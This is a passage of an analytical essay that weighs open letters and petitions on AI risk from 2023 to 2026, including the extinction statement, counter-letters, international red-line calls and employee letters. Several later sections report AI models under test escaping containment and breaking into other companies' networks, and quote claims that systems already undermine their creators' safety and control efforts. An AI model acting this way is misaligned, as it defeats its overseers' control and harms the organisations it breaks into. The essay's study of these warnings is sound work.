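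The employees' signatures are limited evidence of concern. A research engineer does not run the company's public relations, but takes hardly any risk by signing a text that the chief executive has already signed. The three DeepMind researchers who signed the March pause letter without any of their superiors took a greater risk, so each of their signatures is probably better evidence of strong concern than any one of the sixty-odd DeepMind signatures on the May statement.

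### Marketing, favourable rules and present harms

Some critics thought AI companies warned that their own products might kill people because fear is good advertising. The columnist Brian Merchant had made this argument in March, when the pause letter came out. *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) cited his view that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI helped an executive like Altman to sell it. An opinion piece in Undark reasoned that anyone who believes AI is strong enough to end human existence also believes that the people building it are doing something very important. A researcher of artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people at a wide range of tasks), writing in The Conversation, also saw commercial incentives to manufacture fear, and found the argument about extinction closer to seventeenth-century philosophy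 than to computer science.

Other critics suspected that the companies wanted favourable laws. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that the centre's funding was opaque and speculated that its campaign might be linked to the executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times asked the centre who funded it and got no immediate answer. The newspaper also reported that Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and were then included in the discussions when lawmakers wrote it. Rules can also protect a large company from smaller ones. If a developer needs a government licence to train a big model, the cost is trivial for a firm with billions to spend but could shut down a start-up or a volunteer project.

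The timing gives this suspicion some support. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May. Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, and he had also spoken in favour of licences for the makers of the largest models. The week before the statement, he and two other OpenAI executives proposed an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Roose. The Atlantic described a tour of several weeks in which executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google asked for limited regulation. Several researchers and critics told the magazine that the industry's proposals looked toothless and self-serving. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the journalist Natasha Lomas, who noted that the signers asked policymakers to concentrate on reducing risk instead of calling for a pause,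 which would have threatened OpenAI's lead.

Commercial self-interest explains why the executives signed better than it explains why the others did. A philosopher at New York University or a computer scientist in Beijing sells no chatbot and would gain nothing from a licensing scheme. The Undark writer suspected that academics had a motive too, and predicted that a campaign against extinction would end in vague white papers, workshops and donations to university laboratories that used the right language. That motive may apply to some academics, but it hardly fits Hinton, who said he left his job at Google to speak more freely.

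If frightening the public helped to sell AI, Meta had as much reason to sign as OpenAI did, yet its leaders did not. Meta was sharing its language models with outsiders, and licences would have hurt a company that did so. Meta's absence is therefore some evidence against the claim that companies signed to advertise AI, and it is consistent with the claim that they signed to encourage licensing laws. It is also consistent with plain disagreement, because LeCun had long thought the fear of extinction misplaced.

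In *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, Kantrowitz (2023) later allowed that the people who predicted extinction might have reached that conclusion in good faith. By then he objected that others with different intentions were exploiting them, and that the biggest technology firms stood to gain while developers of open models stood to lose. Sincere people could still frighten politicians into bad laws. This version of the charge does not undermine the signatures as a measure of concern, because it does not dispute that the concern was real.

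Critics also objected to the statement's priorities. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist quoted by Salon, dismissed it as a bid for attention by software people. "We have real, existing risks: global warming and nuclear weapons," she wrote. The Undark writer thought that any money spent on preventing extinction would be tiny compared with the effort needed to reverse AI's existing effects on jobs, inequality and the environment.

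Hendrycks answered in the press release that while governments and companies grapple with malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment, they also need to confront the possibility that future AI systems threaten human existence. He pointed out that pandemics had not been on the public's mind before COVID-19, and that countries had managed to cooperate against nuclear war. A week later the centre's newsletter argued that the same measures often address both kinds of danger. It took the example of legal liability from an open letter by the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with the present effects of AI on society. Developers who are liable for harm have to pay for copyright infringement and also for helping somebody make a chemical weapon. The newsletter made the same argument for requiring that people be able to override a system's decision.

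The reply is convincing against the claim that one must choose between risks. Governments regularly deal with several dangers at once, and liability would be an odd thing for a supposed front for the AI companies to demand, since the companies would have to pay. The reply is less convincing against the complaint that the statement drew attention away from other risks. A one-sentence statement can have only one subject, and the Center for AI Safety chose extinction. It mentioned the "important and urgent risks" already under discussion in a preamble that hardly any newspapers quoted.

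### The sentence in official speeches

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter within days and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully" at it, according to the centre's newsletter. The newsletter also reported a change of tone in Washington. A few months earlier the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI, but a new federal research plan called for more work on existential risk from artificial general intelligence. The statement is very unlikely to have caused that change, because a national research plan takes months to write and this one was already out when the newsletter appeared a week after the statement's launch.

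*UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) reports that on 12 June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with the risk of nuclear war. He used their warning to support a new multilateral body for regulating the technology. His paraphrase was stronger than the statement, whose signers had asked for AI to be a global priority alongside nuclear war but had not claimed that the two dangers were equally great. The statement's ambiguity had allowed Schneier to sign it, but within two weeks of publication it had also led to a reading he rejected.

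In her annual speech to the European Parliament on 13 September, von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read out the whole sentence and attributed it to hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts. She introduced it as evidence of "very real threats", but did not mention anyone who disagreed or bring up extinction again. She then asked Parliament to adopt the EU's AI Act as soon as possible, proposed an expert panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and promised start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers. The Commission had proposed the AI Act well before the statement, and giving start-ups more computing power to train their models is a strange response to a risk of extinction. She seems to have quoted the experts to add urgency to policies she already had.

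The fullest official use of the statement came in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), delivered on 26 October, a week before Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He also quoted the sentence in full, but with caveats. He placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", told people not to lose sleep over it, and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. He argued that leaders still had a responsibility to take the warning seriously, because the consequences would be extremely serious even if the chance is small, and because the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. The second reason depends on chief executives, and not only professors, having signed the statement.

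The response in Britain was more substantial than in Brussels. Sunak announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, because only the companies were then testing them and he did not want them "marking their own homework". Like von der Leyen, he proposed a global expert panel, inspired by the IPCC, to report on the state of AI science. But he said Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The extinction statement fitted this policy as easily as it fitted the Commission's policy of passing a law, because the signers had not said what making the risk a priority would involve.

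In the two speeches, both leaders warned mostly about dangers other than extinction, which is relevant to Rofer's fear that extinction would displace everything else. Sunak listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, fraud, cyber-attacks and child sexual abuse before loss of control, and he also wanted the new institute to examine bias and misinformation. Von der Leyen discussed disinformation and risks to privacy before she turned to extinction. Each leader gave extinction a paragraph or two, much more than a head of government would have given it a year before.

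### The letters that disagreed

Three collective statements in 2023 objected to the extinction statement, for different reasons. The most direct reply came from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT (formerly the British Computer Society). It invited signatures on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, and published the letter on 18 July. The letter's first sentence says that AI is not "an existential threat to humanity" and will be "a transformative force for good" if people make the right choices about how to develop and use it (BCS, 2023). The letter also argues that Britain can lead in setting professional and technical standards for people who work in AI, with a code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation", and that "Coded in Britain" could become a byword for ethical AI.

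The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* reported that the chief executive of BCS, Rashik Parmar, said the letter showed the British technology community did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". The letter itself is milder. A signer of the extinction statement could accept nearly all of it, since both camps think the outcome depends on good decisions, and BCS asked for more regulation in its letter than the extinction signers did in their statement. The main disagreement is over the letter's opening denial, which is given without an argument.

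By 14 July 1,374 people had signed, and the organisation planned to keep the letter open until the end of the month. Like other running counts, this one is worthless for comparison, even though it shows nearly four times as many people denying the threat as were on the launch list of those who warned of it. BCS collected signatures for over five weeks and could appeal to tens of thousands of members, so 1,374 was a small fraction of the people it could reach. Innovation News Network's *Over 1,300 experts urge UK Government to recognise the benefits of AI* described signers from universities, industry, health and professional bodies. The selected names that BCS (2023) published, with their consent, include an emeritus professor of computer science at Warwick and the chief digital transformation officer of the health service in Kent and Medway. These are people who run and teach computing,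 but few of them seem to have worked on the most advanced AI models, whereas over 100 of the extinction signers had jobs at the three companies building them. Still, the letter is decent evidence that many British computing professionals found the warning overblown or embarrassing.

On 30 June, European executives published the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, also addressed to the European Council and Parliament. They expressed "serious concerns" about the AI Act, especially the version that Parliament had just adopted, which would regulate foundation models (the large models on which other products are built) regardless of their use. The signers predicted that this would damage Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty without dealing effectively with the challenges ahead. According to The Decoder's *More than 150 European companies say EU AI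 Act is a bad* (2023), they objected to the compliance costs and liability risks, and wanted a regulatory body of industry experts to monitor the law in place of rigid rules. The Next Web (2023) quoted their claim that states with the most powerful models would have a decisive competitive advantage.

Most reports, including Shin's *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* (2023), put the number of people who signed the letter on the EU's draft AI rules at more than 150, while RTÉ's *Draft EU AI rules could hurt Europe* (2023) put it at more than 160. According to AP's *Company executives urge Europe to rethink its world-leading AI rules* (2023), they included the chief executives of Renault and Siemens, an executive director of Heineken and officials at Airbus. LeCun also signed, as did leaders of the supermarket chain Carrefour, the games maker Ubisoft and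 the new French AI company Mistral. Most of these people buy AI or hope to build it, and their letter concerned a law. Their signatures don't show that they think extinction is impossible, because an executive can worry about the distant future and still object to the cost of complying with a law.

The letter counts against one version of the marketing charge, that big companies in general welcomed strict AI rules as a barrier against competitors, because these companies fought the AI Act. It doesn't rule out the narrower suspicion that the few leading firms wanted rules to protect their lead. Mistral, which was trying to catch up with them, had the most obvious reason to object.

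The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised the last of the three at the end of October, on the eve of the Bletchley Park summit. Its signers argued that openness, transparency and broad access make AI safer, and they disputed the idea that tight corporate control of powerful models is the only way to protect society from harm. They did not deny that AI could be dangerous, but they feared that the extinction debate was making such control respectable. Kantrowitz made a similar complaint two weeks later. Somebody could consistently have signed both the Center for AI Safety's statement and Mozilla's, so the two lists of signers do not separate people who were worried about AI from people who were not.

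None of the later warnings seems to have drawn a reply quite like the BCS letter. Campaigns against particular laws continued, and in 2024 start-up founders and academics signed letters opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill on the largest AI models. Like the European executives, they were opposing legislation rather than a warning. The October 2025 call for a prohibition of superintelligence appears to have drawn criticism from individuals but no organised list of names against it. One explanation is that the warnings no longer alarmed the people who disagreed with them, which would be a sign of decay. Another possibility is that opponents no longer needed petitions. In June 2023 legislators in Brussels were writing rules for foundation models and Sunak was preparing a summit, so sceptics had something to stop. By October 2025 the American government had turned against new restrictions on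 AI, and a ban on superintelligence had little prospect of becoming law there, so people who thought the idea absurd could ignore it.

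## Calls by scientists and former leaders for international limits

The extinction statement of May 2023 did not specify what governments should do about the risk. Over the next three years, several groups of scientists and former officials proposed measures, usually limits that states would agree on and enforce together. The organisers of most of these texts invited or vetted the signers, so the lists are more like the initial signatories of an open letter than like petitions anyone can sign.

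### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. The research non-profit FAR.AI organised the first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the founders wanted a shared understanding of the risks and hoped to inform talks between governments.

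The International Dialogues on AI Safety published its statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British summit at Bletchley Park (IDAIS, 2023). The statement urged governments to make developers register advanced models and submit them to third-party audits, and to have procedures for shutting down unsafe systems at once. It also called on companies and governments to spend more on safety research.

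At its second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the group moved from procedures to prohibitions, which it called red lines. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises these as a call for states to prohibit the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction, or conduct cyberattacks. On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. That is weak evidence of official support, because officials can praise a red line without committing to a law.

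The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was mostly about enforcement. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross lines like those drawn in Beijing. An international body would coordinate preparations for emergencies, and over time it could set standards for verification. States could also require compliance for access to their markets. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compared the meeting with the manifesto against nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued in 1955. Only eleven people signed that manifesto, so a statement with few signatories can still have influence.

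By the fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the signers were warning about present systems as well as future ones. They wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for mandatory safety evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards, for red lines that an international body could verify, and for research on systems that are safe by design.

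The table gives the number of names that IDAIS lists for each statement. The Venice count also includes Ya-Qin Zhang, who is not on the IDAIS list but appears as a signatory on FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that grew out of FAR.AI, runs the IDAIS series.

| Meeting | Signers | From Chinese institutions | Also signed the previous statement | Safe AI Forum staff |
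|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | 19 | 4 (21%) | – | 1 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 (54%) | 11 | 1 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 32 | 12 (38%) | 16 | 4 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 (47%) | 19 | 3 |

The Chinese share was about half at the two meetings in China and well below that at the two in Europe. The difference probably reflects who could easily attend, and doesn't show whether Chinese scientists were growing more worried. The hosts may also have had their own motives. Yao argued in Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important hubs for governing AI.

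The Chinese signers are unusual for a letter on AI risk. They include Fu Ying, whom the newsletter AI Safety in China describes as a former vice minister of foreign affairs; the leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; and staff of a research academy under China's industry ministry. People in such posts would probably not sign a text that their government found objectionable. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, two Chinese companies that build large models, were on the Beijing list. American laboratories were nearly absent. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but none of the four lists includes anybody with a post at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

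More than half of each meeting's signers also signed the next statement, and seven people signed all four, though two of those seven run the non-profits behind the series. This return rate is better evidence of concern than the growth from 19 signers to 32, which means little because the size of the room limited attendance and some of the added signers were the organiser's own staff. The signers also helped draft the statements, whereas most people who signed the pause letter first saw a finished text. Signatures on the statements are therefore better evidence of what the signers believe, but they come from a few dozen people whom the organisers invited because of their interest in the subject.

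At a fifth meeting in the series, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 and described in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signers narrowed their subject to cyberattacks and biological misuse. They predicted that groups with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), and asked states to coordinate against this threat.

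### The Elders' letter of February 2024

On 15 February 2024 the Elders published an open letter with the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. The Elders are a group of former presidents, ministers and United Nations officials, chaired at the time by Mary Robinson. They asked world leaders for "long-view leadership" on four threats: the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI.

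The signers were less certain about AI than about the other three threats. They described climate change and pandemics as harms already under way, but wrote that "we do not yet know how significant the emerging risks" of AI will be. They asked governments to finance clean energy, restart arms control talks and conclude a pandemic treaty, but on AI they asked only for a start on building the global governance that would make it "a force for good, not a runaway risk".

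*Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* (Duncan, 2024) reported more than 130 signers at the launch. The Elders (2024) published a selection of names that includes Hinton, Bengio, Max Tegmark, former British prime minister Gordon Brown, former International Atomic Energy Agency head Mohamed ElBaradei, climate activist Vanessa Nakate, and musicians Annie Lennox and Peter Gabriel.

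Anyone could later sign the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*, but few did. Its counter showed 2,672 signatures in August 2026, about a twelfth of the pause letter's total and a fiftieth of the total for the institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Several explanations for the steep drop from the pause letter are more convincing than a decline in concern.

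The most obvious reason is the letter's subject. AI was only one of the four threats it covered, and its one request about AI was vague. People alarmed about the climate had many other petitions to choose from. The letter also asked nothing of companies, so none had a reason to oppose it publicly.

The promotion was also aimed at different people. Ban Ki-moon, The Elders' deputy chair and a former UN secretary-general, wrote in a newsletter that they had published the letter on the eve of the Munich Security Conference, where ministers and heads of government gather. The Elders later asked viewers of a film series to sign, but there seems to have been nothing like the video campaign of 2025. They could speak to ministers directly, so they didn't need a long petition. The signature count had reached 2,672 by July 2025 and did not change in the following year, although the form was still open.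 Either nobody signed in that time or the institute had stopped updating the figure.

The Elders' letter did not do badly relative to its launch list, growing about twentyfold compared with roughly twenty-eightfold for the pause letter. The public does not seem to have simply tired of the institute's warnings, since its next big letter drew far more signatures than either. The Elders' total shows how many people signed a broad and politely worded letter, and is very little evidence of how concerned people were about AI.

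### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Robinson signed the Venice statement in September 2024 and a more ambitious text, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a year later. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (an AI governance non-profit) and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley organised the call. The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it on 22 September 2025 at the UN's eightieth-anniversary meeting in New York.

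The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its signers at launch included more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations, with ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers among them, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

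This was the first call in the series to set governments a deadline, but it did not specify the red lines. The organisers left those to scientists and diplomats and offered only examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons or forbidding systems that people cannot shut down. The scientists in Beijing had named their red lines eighteen months earlier. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* noted that many of them also signed the new call, and at least eleven of the 24 did. They presumably still wanted to prohibit the same systems, but leaving out the list made it easier for economists, former presidents and the actor Stephen Fry to join them.

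The organisers overstated the change when they called the range of signatories unprecedented and a sign of "a new phase of global concern". The extinction statement already had a former president of Estonia and a former UN disarmament chief, and The Elders had gathered more former leaders in 2024. The change among the companies was more interesting. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed, as did Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's chief information security officer. Their chief executives did not, though all three had signed the extinction statement. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, attributed the absence of Altman and Amodei to the demand for binding rules, which is plausible and fits their refusal to sign the pause letter.

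By July 2026 the list had grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Global Call for AI Red Lines accepts only signatories "of significant standing or achievement" and reviews each submission. Its growth of about half in ten months is therefore closer to that of the extinction statement, which roughly doubled in seventeen months, than to that of a public petition.

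### What governments did

The organisers had proposed that states endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, that a UN dialogue in Geneva define more in July, and that by the end of the year either the General Assembly pass a resolution or a group of ministers open negotiations on a treaty. The progress they report consists mostly of six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. One workshop took place in Delhi during the summit, but they do not report that governments there endorsed any red lines.

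They also claim that political leaders "have voiced support for binding international guardrails", and name the American vice president, JD Vance, and Pope Francis. Francis died five months before the launch. The American government opposes any binding rules that could hinder innovation, according to the agency report in NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*.

The closest thing to an official response came on 21 September 2026, almost exactly a year after the launch, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The leaders asked companies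 for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluations. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and convene states when systems cross defined thresholds.

These sitting leaders had more power to act than any of the former leaders, but they did not prohibit anything or specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and American and Chinese companies build most frontier models. The leaders' position on testing was roughly the one the scientists at Ditchley had taken three years earlier, though it is unclear from the text whether the scientists persuaded them. The leaders cited warnings from scientists and executives, but also recent cases of AI systems breaking into real computer networks.

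France and Britain did take part in the next attempt. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that they supported independent evaluations and better incident reporting, and that the developers promised to provide ways to interrupt their models. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

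On 24 November the UN secretary-general was still urging states to act, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if governments met his one-year deadline, they could miss the Global Call's by almost eleven months.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, researchers in AI and cybersecurity published an open letter in response to break-ins that summer by AI models under test. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. The signers made three recommendations, quoted by dpa-AFX. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment at once, starting with air gapping, which cuts the models off from outside networks. Governments and experts should establish an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models internet access. Organisations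 should have to report containment failures to that body, which would record them and eventually make them public.

Toby Walsh, a signatory and AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, compared the reporting system to independent air accident investigations, which let a whole industry learn from one crash. He thought air gapping could have prevented the break-in at the software company Hugging Face, UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body* reports.

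The reported number of signers rose over time. The first agency story had more than 200, another had 350 from 31 countries, and Reuters had around 400. Later reports gave 463 from 34 countries, and by 19 October InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) counted 499. The letter was evidently gathering names after publication, so 463 is an intermediate count. The roughly 400 names in early reports slightly exceed the number on the extinction statement at its launch, whereas one would expect fewer if scientists had grown tired of warnings.

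However, the text was easier to accept than most of its predecessors. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the signers' description of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is nonsense could agree with that. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun, who did not sign, thinks the incidents mainly reflected engineering failures, which is close to part of what the signers wrote. He disagrees with them about what the failures imply about AI, and probably about the need for a new international body. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters a few days before the letter came out that the AI Act was sufficient.

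### Longer lists, but not steadily sharper demands

The lists of names grew after October 2023, from 19 at Ditchley to more than 130 for The Elders, more than 200 for the Global Call and nearly 500 for the letter of October 2026. But the organisers, invitations and methods of collecting names were different each time, and the only part of the series with a constant method stayed at 32 names from Venice to Shanghai. The pause letter and the extinction statement, published a few months before October 2023, both had longer launch lists than the Global Call, so the rise is partly a result of starting the count with a few deliberately small meetings.

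The demands did not become steadily more specific over time. PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) describes a letter that Bengio, Gary Marcus and others signed the day before the Ditchley statement. The letter asked for a treaty with global limits on the computation used to train a model, a joint research laboratory modelled on CERN, and a commission to monitor compliance. Few later texts are as concrete. The signers of the dialogues' statements added detail from one meeting to the next, at least through the Venice meeting. The Elders' text and the Global Call were vaguer than the statements before them, except that the Global Call set a deadline.

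The October 2026 letter is specific again, but its demand is weaker than the one two dozen scientists made in Beijing in March 2024, when they wanted states to prohibit the development of AI systems able to conduct cyberattacks. By October 2026 such systems existed and had broken into several organisations, and nearly 500 scientists asked the laboratories to keep them off the internet at first.

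## Letters from employees of AI companies

The professors and former presidents who called for international limits risked very little by signing. Employees who sign a warning about their own company's products may lose a promotion, their job, their standing in a small industry or, because AI companies pay staff partly in shares, a lot of money. People who are only mildly worried will rarely take that risk, so an employee's signature on such a warning is better evidence of concern than a former president's. Employees also know more than outsiders, because they see test results and accidents months before the public does, if the public sees them at all.

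Employees of AI companies are not a neutral sample. Few people who think AI is unimportant apply for a job at OpenAI, and owning its shares gives employees a reason to believe the company is building something momentous. Some employees also leave after quarrels. Their letters are therefore more useful for comparing insiders' views at different times than for judging whether those views are right.

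### Thirteen signers in June 2024

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eight of the thirteen had already left those companies. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

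The signers described risks ranging from deeper inequality, through manipulation and misinformation, to a loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction". This list included the present harms that critics said the extinction statement had left out. The signers did not ask anyone to build AI differently. They argued that the companies hold much private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, that they have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public, and that they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold a company to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks were not yet illegal.

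They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

- to neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding pay or shares they have already earned;
- to create a verifiably anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
- to let current and former staff raise such concerns openly, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
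- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

On the last point the signers made a concession. Once a proper anonymous process exists, they accepted, employees should try it before going public.

The first demand came out of a dispute at OpenAI, which had been asking departing employees to give up the right to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had set up an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Altman, the chief executive. Neither meets the demand for a recipient outside the company, and the committee is poorly suited to handling complaints about Altman himself.

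The four anonymous signers at OpenAI were certainly less than 1 per cent of its staff, but the small number proves little, because a letter about the fear of speaking will always undercount the people who are afraid. The letter's mixture of grievances is a bigger problem for measuring concern. An engineer angry about a gagging clause could have signed it without expecting AI to kill anyone, although the preamble about extinction would probably have put off a real sceptic.

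### A letter for a law in September 2024

Three months later, on 9 September 2024, a larger group of around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed a specific bill, California's SB 1047 (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). The bill would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models and protected employees who spoke up about risks. Both houses of the state legislature had passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to decide whether to sign it. The employees warned that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, for example by making biological weapons easier to obtain.

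Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* presented the letter as a revolt. That description fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because OpenAI's management opposed the bill, while Anthropic's leaders had decided after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Opponents outside the companies included Nancy Pelosi, the mayor of San Francisco, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley, complained that the bill had been written without input from technology experts. The staff letter was a fair, if late, reply to that complaint. The Los Angeles Times (2024) also listed Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety among the bill's supporters.

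Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide, because 32 of the top 50 AI companies on a *Forbes* list were based in California.

By October 2024, about 110 signers of the extinction statement had listed a job at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The September letter on SB 1047 drew roughly as many signers, though its organisers also accepted former employees and people from Meta. The extinction statement committed nobody to anything, and the employees who signed it were following their own chief executives. The SB 1047 letter asked for binding rules, and its signers at OpenAI contradicted their management. If a stronger and riskier request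 drew as many names, concern inside the companies had probably not faded in the sixteen months between the two.

AI company employees do not seem to have published a letter of this size about AI risk the following year. Some, such as Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines instead.

### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number of signatories rose to 1,171 a day later and eventually reached 1,386.

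The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. They argued that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but it could go faster than people can understand or control the results, and society may then need to buy time. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it, and nobody yet has the technical and legal means to slow everyone together. They therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

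*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) makes clear that the employees asked the government to make it possible to slow AI development. They could want that option without necessarily wanting a slowdown. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report carried by ABC11, missed this distinction and opened by saying that staff had urged the government to slow development.

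The organisers listed twenty prominent signatories first. Eight worked at Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Three worked at OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Four worked at Google, including Anca Dragan, its vice-president for AI safety, and three at Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its AI division. The other two were Zaremba, who signed again, this time from OpenAI's foundation, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. Jan Leike, who signed the extinction statement while at OpenAI, signed this one from Anthropic.

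OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied to CNN by the next day. On the day of publication, Altman suggested on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time "to harden around these new capability levels".

Of the first 1,171 signers, 76 left a personal comment. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years at Google measuring what AI models can do, called the recent pace a shock. Laura Weidinger, also of Google, was much less alarmed and began with the possibility that AI might be as transformational as electricity. Christian Ryan, a foreign national at Anthropic, cared most about the United States leading the effort. The commenters were probably more worried than the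 other signers, but their concerns differed.

### Why the list grew

| | A Right to Warn | Letter on SB 1047 | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2024 | September 2024 | July 2026 |
| Names at publication | 13, of whom 6 anonymous | About 120 | 1,134 |
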